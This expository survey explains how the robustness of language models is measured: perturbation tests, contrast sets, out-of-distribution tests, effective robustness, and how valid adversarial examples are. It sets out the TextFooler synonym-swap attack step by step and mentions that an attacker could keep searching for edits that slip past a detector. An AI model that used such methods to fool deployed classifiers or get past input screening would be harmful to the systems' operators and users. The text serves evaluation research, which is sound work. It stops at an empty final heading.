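# How far benchmark datasets can be trusted to measure the robustness of language models across model families

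## What it means to test a language model's robustness

A language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from large amounts of text and uses them to classify or write text. Developers usually judge a model by its accuracy on a benchmark, a public collection of questions with known answers. These questions generally come from the same source as the examples the model learned from, so a high score shows that the model performs well on similar input. Robustness is how well it performs when the input changes, for example when a user misspells a word or writes about shoes instead of a film.

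Researchers define robustness in different ways. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021), a survey of natural language processing (NLP), fits most of these definitions into one scheme. A model f is trained on pairs of inputs and correct answers from a distribution D, then tested on pairs (x′, y′) from another distribution D′. Its robust accuracy is the probability that f(x′) = y′ for a pair drawn from D′. The scheme doesn't specify where D′ comes from, and testers produce it in quite different ways.

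### Five things to do to a film review

Different tests of a language model's robustness measure different things. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which introduced a software toolkit for attacking language models, gives an example using a sentiment classifier built on BERT, a model that Google released in 2018. The classifier labelled the sentence "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence, but when "spotless" replaced "perfect", it labelled the sentence negative with 100% confidence. A tester could also check robustness by misspelling a word ("perfromance") or by giving the classifier a review of some shoes instead.

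A perturbation test alters the input in a way that should not affect the correct answer and counts how often the model's output changes. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call this an invariance test. When they swapped two adjacent characters in tweets about airlines, the output changed for 5.2% of tweets with BERT, 3.8% with RoBERTa (a close relative of BERT that had more pretraining data) and 10.4% with Amazon's commercial sentiment service. The test avoids the cost of labelling tweets because it compares the model's two outputs with each other, not with the correct answer. For the same reason, a classifier that answers "positive" to everything would pass perfectly.

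An adversarial attack uses the same sort of edit but searches for one that does damage. Morris and colleagues break every attack into a goal (usually a wrong answer), constraints on what counts as a fair edit, a way of generating edits, and a search method. The "spotless" example came from TextFooler, an attack that Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, designed. It works roughly like this:

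1. Delete each word of the review in turn, note how far the model's confidence in the right answer falls, and rank the words accordingly.
2. Take the most influential word and collect up to 50 near-synonyms. Throw out those with the wrong part of speech and those that shift the meaning of the sentence too far, as estimated by a separate model.
3. Submit the remaining versions to the target model. If any of them flips the answer, stop and keep the flip closest in meaning to the original. Otherwise keep the replacement that lowered the model's confidence most, and go on to the next word.

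The attack took an average of 1,134 queries per review against BERT on long film reviews. Its success depends heavily on the search for which words to replace. On short film reviews, the full attack cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but chose them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%. A low score under attack therefore shows that inputs causing a model to fail lie close to ordinary ones and that a determined person can find them. It is much weaker evidence of how often ordinary users will encounter such inputs.

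Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) made more or less that complaint in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, and preferred changes that occur naturally. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test set holds text from a different source than the training data. They trained classifiers on short reviews by critics and tested them on long reviews by the public, then did the reverse; they also divided Amazon reviews by product and Yelp reviews by cuisine. Accuracy does not always fall on an OOD test. A BERT model trained to compare sentences from telephone conversations scored 81.4% on more telephone conversations, 80.8% on face-to-face conversations and 82.3% on letters. The model may be robust to that change, or the letters may just be easier, and an OOD test has no before-and-after pair to show which.

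A challenge set tests for a suspected flaw in how models reach their answers. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models decide whether one sentence follows from another largely by checking whether the words match. Their challenge set, HANS, contains pairs such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor", where word matching gives the wrong answer. Four models that did well on the standard test mostly scored under 10% on such pairs, when guessing would have given 50%. Ribeiro and colleagues ran a similar test for sentiment, with sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". BERT failed on 84.8% of them and RoBERTa on 7.2%, although their ordinary accuracy differed by only about two points.

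To build a contrast set, an expert edits the text slightly so that the correct answer changes, whereas a synonym swap leaves it the same. In an example from *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020), a review complaining that a film "fails miserably" to connect with its audience becomes one in which the film "creates a deep connection". The model passes only if it answers correctly on every member of the set, a measure called contrast consistency. The always-positive classifier does well on invariance tests but fails this one, so Wang and colleagues treat the two approaches as complementary. Gardner and colleagues also kept models out of the editing process so that the examples would not be biased towards one model's quirks. They concede that although a bad result shows that something is wrong, a good one can't show that everything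 is right, because nobody can label every possible input near a given review. This limit applies to all five kinds of test.

The boundaries between these kinds are loose. *Robustness Gym* (Goel, Rajani and colleagues, 2021) lists four kinds and groups HANS with ordinary benchmarks. One of the four involves scoring the model separately on part of the data, such as film reviews shorter than 50 words, without changing any text.

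### The datasets that keep coming back

Most of this work uses a small set of datasets. *The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) still lists SST-2, IMDB, AG News, SNLI, MultiNLI (usually called MNLI) and SQuAD among the common benchmarks, though most predate BERT.

| Dataset | Task | Source of the text | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Sentiment | Short film reviews by critics | Choose positive or negative |
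| IMDB | Sentiment | Full-length film reviews by the public, about 215 words each | Choose positive or negative |
| AG News | Topic | Titles and descriptions of news articles | Choose world, sports, business or science/technology |
| SNLI | Natural language inference | Sentence pairs derived from image captions | Decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither |
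| MNLI | Natural language inference | Sentence pairs from several genres, among them fiction, transcribed speech and government reports | The same as for SNLI |
| QQP | Duplicate questions | Pairs of questions from the website Quora | Decide whether both ask the same thing |
| SQuAD | Reading comprehension | Wikipedia passages with questions about them | Find the answer in the passage |
| MMLU | Exam questions | School, university and professional subjects | Pick the right option |

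Small decisions made in building a dataset affect any robustness test based on it. *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness* (2022) notes that IMDB's negative reviews gave the film 4 out of 10 or less and its positive ones 7 or more. A classifier can therefore do very well on IMDB without ever seeing a lukewarm review. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) point out that MMLU's questions are all independent of one another, so it has no near-identical pairs for checking a model's consistency. They suggest that someone write a contrast version.

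### Model families, and two ways of using a model

Models belong to the same family if they share an architecture and a pretraining lineage. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from raw text. Nearly all the models considered here are Transformers, a type of neural network with three main layouts.

Encoder-only models such as BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa process the whole text at once, so their internal representation of each word draws on the words before and after it. They learn by filling in blanks, and to classify a review they need a small extra layer that turns the representation into a label. Decoder-only models such as GPT-2, OPT and Llama work from left to right and learn to predict the next word. Encoder-decoder models such as T5 read the input with an encoder and write the answer as text with a decoder. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned 19 models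 across these three layouts, with 60 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Two models can share a layout and still belong to different families, as GPT-2 and OPT do. Closed products such as GPT, Claude and Gemini are harder to classify because, as Yuan and colleagues note, their developers do not disclose the architecture or the training data, so outsiders often have to rely on little more than the product name.

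Test results also depend on whether the tester fine-tunes the model or prompts it. Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further on a particular dataset. For example, training on the 25,000 labelled reviews in IMDB's training set turns the model into a specialist film-review classifier. Prompting leaves the model unchanged. The tester writes an instruction, perhaps adds a few solved examples, and reads the answer. Most of the evidence from 2018 to 2023 concerns fine-tuned models, but most people now use language models by prompting them.

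Terms used to describe the robustness of fine-tuned classifiers are harder to apply to prompted models. The tester of a fine-tuned classifier chose its training data and knows what lies outside it, but a prompted model may have been trained on almost anything. Gupta and colleagues ran contrast sets on Flan-T5-11B, a T5 model with extra training in following instructions, and that training had included data from all but one of the datasets they used. The prompt is also a new source of variation. Kumar and Mishra (2025), in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, list cases in which rewording an instruction or reordering the options of a multiple-choice question changes the answer. A score from a single prompt therefore reflects both the model and the prompt.

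Prompted models can also be too weak at the task for a robustness test to be informative. Gupta and colleagues required a model to score at least 85% on ordinary test data before they tested it on challenge sets. Mistral-7B, with a few examples in the prompt, stayed under 70% on natural language inference. It is a small model from 2023, though, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

### One test for everybody, or a fresh attack on each model

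Researchers can run an attack once and give every model the same altered texts, or they can run the attack afresh on each model. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) took the first approach in *Adversarial GLUE*. They started with GLUE, a standard set of language tasks that includes SST-2, QQP and MNLI, and searched for edits that worked against versions of BERT and RoBERTa. They then had people check the results, added some human-written examples, and published 4,978 test items.

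In the IMDB experiments of Jin and colleagues, a fixed set of altered reviews and fresh attacks on each model ranked BERT and WordCNN in opposite orders. The researchers collected the altered reviews that BERT had misclassified and gave them to WordCNN, a much simpler network without BERT's pretraining. WordCNN classified 84.1% of them correctly, which would make it look far more robust than BERT, but BERT scores zero on this set only because the researchers selected reviews it had got wrong. When they ran TextFooler against each model directly, WordCNN's accuracy on IMDB fell from 89.2% to 0.0%, while BERT's fell to 13.6%.

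Fixed test sets and fresh attacks are both valid ways to measure robustness. A fixed set shows how a model does on particular hard texts. Every model gets the same texts, people can check them beforehand, and anyone can repeat the test. A fresh attack shows how easily someone with access to a particular model could find an input that breaks it, which is what a company worried about spammers wants to know. Researchers often report the result as an attack success rate, the share of initially correct answers that the attack turns wrong. However, each model faces somewhat different texts, and usually nobody has checked most of them.

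### Reliability, validity and the empty cells

Any robustness score may be unreliable, meaning that the result would not recur with other examples, datasets or models. A separate concern is that the score may be invalid, meaning that it does not measure robustness in the first place.

Reliability depends partly on sampling error. Jin and colleagues tested on 1,000 examples at a time, so sampling error alone gives a score like the 68.3% above a margin of about three points either way. More examples would shrink that margin but would not show whether the finding holds for news stories instead of film reviews, or for a model with a different design. The 2022 paper on pretrained Transformers took its selection of models from Hendrycks and colleagues, and the two papers' titles alone show that their conclusions differ.

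Problems with validity are harder to see. If a synonym swap changes what a review means, a model that changes its answer has not made an error. When Wang and colleagues had five people label each machine-altered candidate for *Adversarial GLUE*, at least four of the five agreed on the original label for only around 10% of the candidates. Scores can also be reliable without measuring robustness. For example, an attack that garbled every text beyond recognition would consistently lower every model's accuracy on every dataset. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test can instead be too easy. Gupta and colleagues found 14 pairings of training and test data on which some fine-tuned model scored above 90% on familiar text and lost no more than three points on the supposedly OOD text. They doubt that those pairings can still reveal much about robustness.

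Robustness tests can be arranged in a grid of datasets, models and kinds of test, and any single paper fills only a few cells. Jin and colleagues filled 21 with their main attack, using seven datasets and three models on each, and BERT was the only model tested on all seven. McCoy and colleagues trained four models on one dataset and tested them on one challenge set. Gupta and colleagues covered much more than most. They reviewed 177 papers from 2020 to 2022 and kept 101 pairings of training and test data, which makes 1,919 cells for 19 models, not counting attacks or contrast sets. Testing all 19 models on contrast sets for ten datasets, with three training runs each, would have meant training 570 models, so they prompted Flan-T5-11B instead and used its results to represent the other models.

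The grid also keeps growing. Kumar and Mishra, who complain that the field has no standard definition or unified benchmark, offer a working definition that also includes factual accuracy, safety and fairness, each of which brings its own tests. New models arrive every few weeks with their cells empty, so anyone choosing among them has to reason from the cells already filled. In 2019, one attack reduced BERT's accuracy on short film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%. It is unclear what that result implies about BERT on exam questions, or about a Llama model that nobody has attacked.

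## How robustness is scored

BERT's accuracy on short film reviews fell from 86.0% to 11.5%. Researchers can report this result as an accuracy of 11.5%, a loss of 74.5 points, or a loss of 87% of the answers BERT originally had right. These measures can rank the robustness of two models differently if the models start from different accuracies.

### Accuracy, drops and attack success

A model's clean accuracy, C, is its accuracy on the unaltered test, and P is its accuracy after an attack. In a hypothetical example, model A has a C of 95% and a P of 57%, while model B has a C of 80% and a P of 52%. On 1,000 examples, the attack overturns 380 of A's 950 correct answers and 280 of B's 800.

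| Measure | Formula | Model A | Model B | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after attack | P | 57% | 52% | A |
| Absolute drop | C − P | 38 points | 28 points | B |
| Relative drop | (C − P) / C | 40% | 35% | B |
| Attack success rate | correct answers turned wrong / answers correct at the start | 40% | 35% | B |

A is the better choice for use under constant attack because it still gives more correct answers than B. But A leads only because it started 15 points higher, and B's correct answers are harder to overturn.

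The absolute drop is also flawed, because a model's starting accuracy limits how far it can fall. A third model that fell from 40% to 15% would have the smallest drop of the three, at 25 points, even though it lost 62.5% of its correct answers.

Real results produce the same kind of disagreement. On short film reviews, the attack by Jin and colleagues reduced accuracy to 3.1% for WordLSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time, and to 2.8% for WordCNN. WordLSTM had the higher final accuracy but lost more percentage points (77.6 against 75.2). The difference in final accuracy is three reviews in a thousand, so these data hardly separate the two models.

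Relative drop and attack success rate are equal in the table because the attack changes only examples that the model answered correctly, so accuracy can only fall. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) likewise defines an attack as a search that starts from a correctly classified input. Both measures also assume that the edit does not change the correct answer. Where it does, the attack success rate needs a correction.

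Work on prompted models mostly reports drops in score. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applied typos, stray punctuation, added context and paraphrases to six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU. For each group of edits, it measured the drop from the score on the unedited questions to the score under the most damaging edit. GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, lost 9.3 points to word-level edits such as typos, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B lost 9.4. GPT-5 started from a higher accuracy, so it lost a smaller share of its score. Because only the worst edit counts, a group with more edits has more chances to produce a large drop.

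### Consistency across rewordings

Accuracy can stay nearly the same while many individual answers change. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes a software tool for altering text, including an edit that swaps easily confused words such as "their" and "there". On a multiple-choice science test, this edit barely changed any model's accuracy, yet it changed around fifty answers on each model, making some correct answers wrong and some wrong answers correct. The relative drop in accuracy would be about zero here, but the share of correct answers that turned wrong would be larger.

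Consistency measures this directly. In its simplest form, it is the share of questions that a model answers the same way under every wording. The invariance tests described earlier measure consistency across two wordings, and BERT's result on the airline tweets amounts to a consistency of 94.8%.

Romanou and colleagues use a version that does take correctness into account. For question i, let pᵢ be the share of wordings on which the model answers correctly. The variance of all the right-or-wrong results then splits exactly into two parts:

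total variance = variance of pᵢ between questions + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The first part is large when the model reliably gets some questions right and others wrong. The second is large when its answer to the same question switches between right and wrong as the wording changes. The brittleness score is the second part divided by the total. For example, two models could both average 80% over ten questions, each asked in ten wordings. If one always gets the same eight questions right, its brittleness is 0. If the other gets every question right in eight of the ten wordings, its brittleness is 1.

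Romanou and colleagues found that meaning-preserving edits could account for up to half of a model's variance. This share, the model's brittleness, is hard to interpret without knowing the model's accuracy. Suppose a model answers 98 of 100 questions correctly in every wording and the other two correctly half the time. Its brittleness is 51%, because its total variance is so small. A weaker model with the same two unstable questions, 50 that it always gets right and 48 that it always gets wrong, has a brittleness of 2%. Because the researchers ran each prompt only once, the score also includes ordinary randomness in a model's output, so they call it an upper bound on the effect of wording.

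They also report the range between a model's best and worst scores within a group of edits. Averaged over the six benchmarks, Llama 3.1 70B scored the same on its worst type of paraphrase as on the original wording, so its drop was zero. Its range was still 2.4 points because another type of paraphrase raised its score.

### Effective robustness

The usual measure of robustness to text from a different source is the gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. Several things can cause a gap, and Kumar and Mishra distinguish a change in the inputs from a change in how the inputs relate to the answers. An example of the second is "unpredictable", which is praise for the plot of a thriller but a complaint about the steering of a car. Even when people find the two tests equally hard, the size of the gap tends to depend on the model's in-distribution accuracy.

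Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, set out to remove that last influence. They studied 204 image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and on other sets of photographs with compatible labels. They describe one model that goes from 80% to 75% and another that goes from 90% to 76%. The second is slightly more accurate on the new photographs, but only because it was much more accurate on the old ones, and they would call the first more robust. Their measure, effective robustness, is the accuracy a model achieves on the new test beyond what its accuracy on the old test predicts. The calculation goes like this:

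1. Choose a set of baseline models and measure each one's in-distribution accuracy and OOD accuracy.
2. Convert every accuracy a to logit(a) = ln(a / (1 − a)).
3. Fit a straight line, logit(OOD) = b + w × logit(in-distribution).
4. For the model of interest, read the predicted value z off the line and turn it back into an accuracy with 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).
5. Subtract this predicted accuracy from the accuracy the model actually achieved.

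Suppose the fitted line has intercept b = −1 and slope w = 0.8, and a model scores 90% in-distribution. Then logit(0.9) = ln 9 ≈ 2.197, and the line gives an out-of-distribution logit of −1 + 0.8 × 2.197 ≈ 0.758, which converts back to 68.1%. If the model scores 72% on the out-of-distribution test, its effective robustness is about +3.9 points.

The same line predicts 52.7% out-of-distribution for a model that scores 80% in-distribution. A typical baseline model would have a gap of about 27 points at 80% and about 22 points at 90%. The raw gap would make the 90% model look more robust, although both models perform exactly as the line predicts.

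#### Why the logit scale

Raising accuracy from 98% to 99% halves the error rate, but on an ordinary scale it looks the same size as a rise from 50% to 51%. On the logit scale, it covers about the same distance as a rise from 50% to 67%. A line fitted on the ordinary scale can also predict accuracies above 100%, which the logit scale prevents.

The choice of scale is mostly empirical. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) compared the scales on two pairs of image datasets and obtained an R² (the share of variation that the line explains) of 0.98 on the ordinary scale and 1.0 on the logit scale. The probit scale, which uses the normal distribution and has nearly the same shape as the logit scale, fit equally well. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021), R² was 0.998 for logit and 0.996 for probit on one dataset, and 0.996 for logit and 0.995 for probit on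 another. These differences are small, and the scale matters most when the models cover a wide range of accuracies.

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) also gives a theoretical argument. It assigns each model a skill s and each image a difficulty, and assumes that the chance of a correct answer rises with skill minus difficulty along a cumulative normal curve. If the difficulties are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², a model's probit-scaled accuracy is (s − μ) / √(1 + σ²), which is linear in s. A second test set has its own μ and σ, but the models keep their skills, so their probit-scaled accuracies on the two sets fall on a straight line when plotted against each other.

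*Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) found that a line made of two straight pieces fit the ImageNet data almost exactly as well as the probit line, and suggested that the good probit fit might be a coincidence. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that the trend stays curved even after the probit conversion when a dataset contains spurious correlations, which are patterns that accompany the right answer without being the reason for it. Word overlap is one such pattern in natural language inference. If these image results carry over to text, a straight baseline could credit a model with robustness on a challenge set such as HANS when the model only sits on a curved part of the trend.

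### The baseline and the reference dataset

Effective robustness depends on which models are used to fit the line. Taori and colleagues used 78 standard models, with no special robustness training and no data beyond the usual ImageNet training set. Including models with more training data could have changed the line, and with it the models' scores. In the constructed example, raising the intercept from −1 to −0.7 raises the prediction at 90% from 68.1% to 74.2%. The model that scores 72% then goes from 3.9 points above expectation to 2.2 below it, even though its answers are the same.

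The quality of the fit matters too. The standard models' ImageNet accuracy predicted their accuracy on ImageNetV2, a repeat of the original test set, almost perfectly (r² = 1.00), but on one set of video frames r² was only 0.83. Being two points above the line is therefore much better evidence of robustness on ImageNetV2 than on the video frames. To show this uncertainty, Taori and colleagues resampled the models 1,000 times and fitted a new line each time.

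A model can also rise above the line while becoming less accurate. On a test that used the worst frame from each short stretch of video, models trained to resist adversarial attacks had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points, but those built on ResNet-50, a common image network, were on average 8.5 points less accurate than the same network without that training. They had lost so much ordinary accuracy that the line predicted very low accuracy for them on the video test. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is a model's accuracy on the new test with a given treatment minus its accuracy without it. They argue that a treatment is useful only if both measures are positive.

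The choice of in-distribution test is a more serious problem for comparing model families. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared image models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The YFCC models mostly looked more robust when in-distribution accuracy was measured on ImageNet, but the ImageNet models did when it was measured on a YFCC test set. In each case, the models trained on other data scored lower on the in-distribution test, so the line predicted lower accuracy for them under distribution shift and they exceeded that prediction more easily.

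Their remedy is to use one in-distribution test for each training source and fit a plane instead of a line:

logit(OOD) = b + w₁ × logit(accuracy on test 1) + w₂ × logit(accuracy on test 2)

With ImageNet alone as the reference, models trained on another captioned collection, LAION, had an average effective robustness of 5.96 points. With both references, it was 0.00. The plane also fit the data far better, with R² rising from 0.216 to 0.982 on a test of drawings and other renditions. Shi and colleagues also tested LAION models that other groups had trained and that were not used in the fit. Their average advantage shrank from 22.6 points to 1.3.

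The remedy requires knowing what every model trained on, so it cannot be used on closed products, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge. Their experiments all used images, but the mechanism is not specific to images. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) covers over 350 question-answering models. It uses SQuAD as the only reference and fits the line to fully fine-tuned models. A prompted model that never trained on SQuAD could look robust in this study for the same reason the YFCC models did on ImageNet.

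### One attack, different settings

Two studies can use the same formula and the same named attack and still produce scores that nobody should compare.

A model's robustness score depends partly on how many queries the attack is allowed. The attack by Jin and colleagues needed 166 queries on average against BERT on film reviews of about 20 words, and 4,403 on news articles of about 885 words. If a tester stopped every attack after 1,000 queries, few attacks on the reviews would be affected, but many on the articles would end early. These would count as failed attacks, so BERT would seem more robust on news than on reviews. A limit can also favour one model over another. On long film reviews, the attack needed an average of 524 queries against WordCNN and 1,134 against BERT, so the same limit would end attacks on BERT early more often.

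The choice of which edits to allow has an even larger effect. Morris and colleagues kept TextFooler's search method but tightened its similarity thresholds for words and whole sentences and added a grammar checker. The success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. They also found that, under identical constraints, TextFooler succeeded less often than an earlier attack based on a genetic algorithm, which combines and selects edits over many rounds. TextFooler had been reported as the more successful of the two, but with a looser word-similarity threshold of 0.5, against 0.75 for the earlier attack. The 0.5 figure is itself open to question, because Jin and colleagues' TextFooler paper gives the setting as 0.7.

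Simple perturbations that involve no search have the same problem. Tran argues that because each research group writes its own code for the edits, "typos" may mean different changes in different papers. His tool is meant to fix this with 68 separately named edits. Several of these are kinds of typo, including random character errors, imitations of how people mistype, and typos written by a language model. The order of edits also matters. Capitalising each word of "hello world" and then deleting the space gives "HelloWorld", while deleting the space first gives "Helloworld". When an edit involves chance, such as choosing which words to misspell, the tool records the random seed so that other groups can reproduce the same text.

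Tran gives incompatible code as the reason for building the tool, but he evaluates the tool itself and does not measure how much scores differ between implementations. Romanou and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that scores do differ, since they found that adding more edits of one type lowered performance further. Two groups that both test "typos" but misspell different numbers of words should therefore expect different results from the same model.

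### A constant answer and a coin toss

The always-positive classifier from earlier and a model that guesses at random each time are both useless, which makes them good checks on these measures. Both are tested on sentiment data that is half positive and half negative. The table shows their scores under fixed edits and on an equally balanced OOD test. Effective robustness uses the line constructed above.

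| Measure | Always "positive" | Random guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after the edits | 50% | 50% |
| Absolute and relative drop | 0 | 0 |
| Correct answers that turn wrong | 0% | 50% |
| Consistency over two wordings | 100% | 50% |
| Brittleness over many wordings | 0 | close to 1 |
| In-distribution to OOD gap | 0 | 0 |
| Effective robustness | +23.1 points | +23.1 points |

The constant model gets a perfect score on every measure except accuracy. The guesser scores well on measures where broken and repaired answers cancel out, and badly on those that track individual answers. A search attack could never change the constant model's answer, but it needs only one wrong answer per review from the guesser, so a few repeated queries for each review would bring the guesser's accuracy close to zero.

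The effective robustness of +23.1 points is an artefact. At 50% in-distribution accuracy, the line predicts an OOD accuracy of 26.9%, far below the 50% that guessing achieves on a two-way test. Because the logit scale has its floor at 0% instead of at chance level, a straight-line fit is not meaningful near chance. Taori and colleagues found a similar problem with ImageNet-A, a test set made only of photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 all scored near chance on it, and more accurate models improved steeply, so Taori and colleagues had to fit the line in two pieces.

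Testers can avoid some of this by excluding weak models. Shi and colleagues dropped models with an ImageNet accuracy below 5%. Gupta and colleagues set a minimum of 85% before using challenge sets, which would exclude both of the useless models here. But a minimum accuracy works only if the test is reasonably balanced. If 90% of the reviews were positive, the constant model would score 90% and pass, with no drop and perfect consistency, despite getting every negative review wrong.

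## Whether altered examples keep their correct labels

Any score based on altered text is accurate only if the edits left the correct answers unchanged. If an edit changed the answer, a model that responds correctly to the new wording is marked wrong.

Replacing a word with a synonym can change an example's correct label, because few pairs of words mean the same thing in every sentence. Thesauruses list "laughable" as a synonym of "funny", but "The dialogue is funny" is praise and "The dialogue is laughable" is a complaint. A sentiment classifier that changes its prediction from positive to negative is correct, but the tester, still using the original label, records a successful attack.

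In natural language inference, the label depends on how two sentences relate, so changing a word in either one can make the label wrong. Gupta and colleagues give an MNLI example that pairs "The game of billiards is also hot" with "People hate playing billiards". The label is contradiction, since "hot" means popular. PWWS, an attack that takes synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet, changed "hot" to "blistering". People could hate a blistering game, so the sentences no longer contradict each other. A T5 model labeled the altered pair neutral, which counted as a successful attack. In another pair, "three strategies" became "leash strategies", because "leash" is also a hunting term for a set of three. The new sentence no longer clearly contradicts a claim that there were seven.

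*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) treats being a WordNet synonym as only the minimum requirement for a valid word swap, because a synonym may not fit the words around it.

### How Adversarial GLUE filtered its examples

Wang and colleagues put the candidates for *Adversarial GLUE* through automatic filters before people saw them. For typos and word swaps, the procedure went like this:

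1. Attack sentences from GLUE, using three source models based on BERT and RoBERTa, and keep only the altered texts that fool all three.
2. Discard any text in which the attack changed more than 15% of the words.
3. Recruit workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Train each of them on 20 unaltered examples, and keep those who get at least 85% right. Out of 100 recruits for each task, 70 qualified for SST-2 and 33 for MNLI.
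4. Show each remaining text to five workers. Keep it if at least four agree and their answer is the original label.

Only about 10% of the generated examples passed every step, and most of the rest were rejected before anyone saw them. The table shows the outcomes of the successful attacks on two of the datasets, averaged over five word-level methods.

| Outcome | SST-2 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Did not fool all three source models | 61.5% | 41.4% |
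| Had too many changed words | 16.0% | 39.4% |
| Fewer than four workers agreed | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Workers agreed on a different label | 3.9% | 5.0% |
| Kept | 10.4% | 5.6% |

Workers therefore saw about 22% of the SST-2 candidates and 19% of the MNLI ones. Of those, 47% and 29% survived.

Some of that loss is ordinary human error, since people also mislabel unaltered examples. Individually, the qualified workers labeled 89.2% of unaltered SST-2 examples and 80.4% of unaltered MNLI examples correctly. If their mistakes were independent, about 91% of unaltered SST-2 examples and 75% of unaltered MNLI examples would pass the four-out-of-five rule. The 47% and 29% for altered examples are better compared with these rates than with 100%, and they are still far lower.

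None of these figures measures how often an attack's unfiltered output makes labels incorrect. Requiring an edit to fool three models favours edits that change the meaning, since any competent model should change its answer to those. The limit on changed words has the opposite effect.

Texts with typos survived the workers' review much more often than texts with synonym swaps. Wang and colleagues used TextBugger to create typos, and of the resulting texts that reached the workers, 78% survived on SST-2 and 65% on MNLI. For TextFooler's synonym swaps, the figures were 37% and 22%. People can usually work out what a misspelled word was, which they can't do when an attack has replaced the word.

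### Five attacks on 19 models

Gupta and colleagues measured how much the reported success of attacks depends on assuming that altered examples keep their correct labels. They fine-tuned their 19 models on MNLI and AG News, then ran five attacks on 100 test examples from each dataset.

| Attack | What it does to important words |
|---|---|
| TextFooler | Replaces them with near-synonyms, chosen by a numerical measure of word similarity |
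| PWWS | Replaces them with WordNet synonyms |
| BAE | Replaces them, or adds to them, with words that BERT predicts would fit the gap |
| TextBugger | Mixes typos with word swaps |
| DeepWordBug | Changes only their characters |

GPT-4 then labelled the altered texts, because recruiting and training people to do it would have been expensive. The researchers also trained a BERT classifier to tell ordinary texts from TextFooler's versions of them, and used it as the detector against all five attacks.

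Let C be the set of examples that a model got right before the attack. For an example x, let x′ be the altered text, y the original label and f(x′) the model's answer. The usual attack success rate is the share of C for which f(x′) ≠ y. The corrected measure adds two conditions:

corrected success rate = share of C for which f(x′) ≠ y **and** y′ = y **and** d(x′) = "real"

Here y′ is the correct label for the altered text, as judged by GPT-4, and d(x′) is the detector's output. An attack now succeeds only if the model mislabels the altered text, the correct label is unchanged, and the detector does not flag the text.

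On MNLI, TextFooler, PWWS and TextBugger changed the correct label in about 40% of cases, averaged over the models. BAE changed it more often and DeepWordBug less often. BAE's rate is high because it chooses words that fit the gap, and such a word can mean the opposite of the one it replaces. In one MNLI pair, BAE changed "smiled" to "shuddered" in the first sentence, while the second still described a pleased expression. DeBERTa and GPT-4 both classified the pair as a contradiction. On AG News, the correct label changed in 11% to 32% of cases.

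The corrected success rates were far lower than the usual ones. Against GPT2-XL, the largest GPT-2 model, TextFooler's success rate on MNLI fell from 94.9% to 6%. Of the five attacks, DeepWordBug's success rate fell least on MNLI, by 51.5 points, and it fell by 20.3 points on AG News.

### Label changes and the detector

The fall from 94.9% to 6% combines two corrections, one for changed labels and one for attacks caught by the detector. Label changes probably explain less than half of the fall. If TextFooler changed labels for GPT2-XL at the average rate of 40%, and all of these cases had counted as successes, removing them would leave a success rate of about 55%. The detector would then have to catch around 89% of the valid attacks to bring the rate down to 6%.

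This split also depends on which correction comes first. If the detector caught 89% of all altered texts, applying it first would lower the success rate to about 10%, and label changes would explain only the remaining drop to 6%. The 6% is a poor measure of GPT2-XL's own robustness, because TextFooler still overturned roughly half of the model's correct answers when only the labels were corrected.

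There is a reasonable case for counting the detector. Gupta and colleagues expect an AI system to have a defence of this kind, and a company that screens its inputs would want to know how well the whole system resists attacks. But a detector that flagged everything would reduce any attack's success to zero and make the system useless, so they also report false alarms. The detector flagged 6.61% of ordinary MNLI examples and 0.83% of ordinary AG News examples as attacks.

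The detector is mostly unhelpful for comparing models because it is a separate classifier, so its successes are not evidence about the model it protects. Because it was trained on TextFooler's edits, it was also especially good at catching TextFooler and worse at catching BAE. On MNLI it caught 40% to 84% of the valid examples from the other three attacks.

Each attack also stopped searching once the model's answer changed, whether or not the detector would flag the edit. An attacker who knew about the detector could keep searching for an edit that passed it, so the corrected rate may be too optimistic even for the system as a whole. It makes more sense to count an attack as successful only if the example's correct label is unchanged, and to report the detector's performance separately.

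### How far to trust GPT-4's labels

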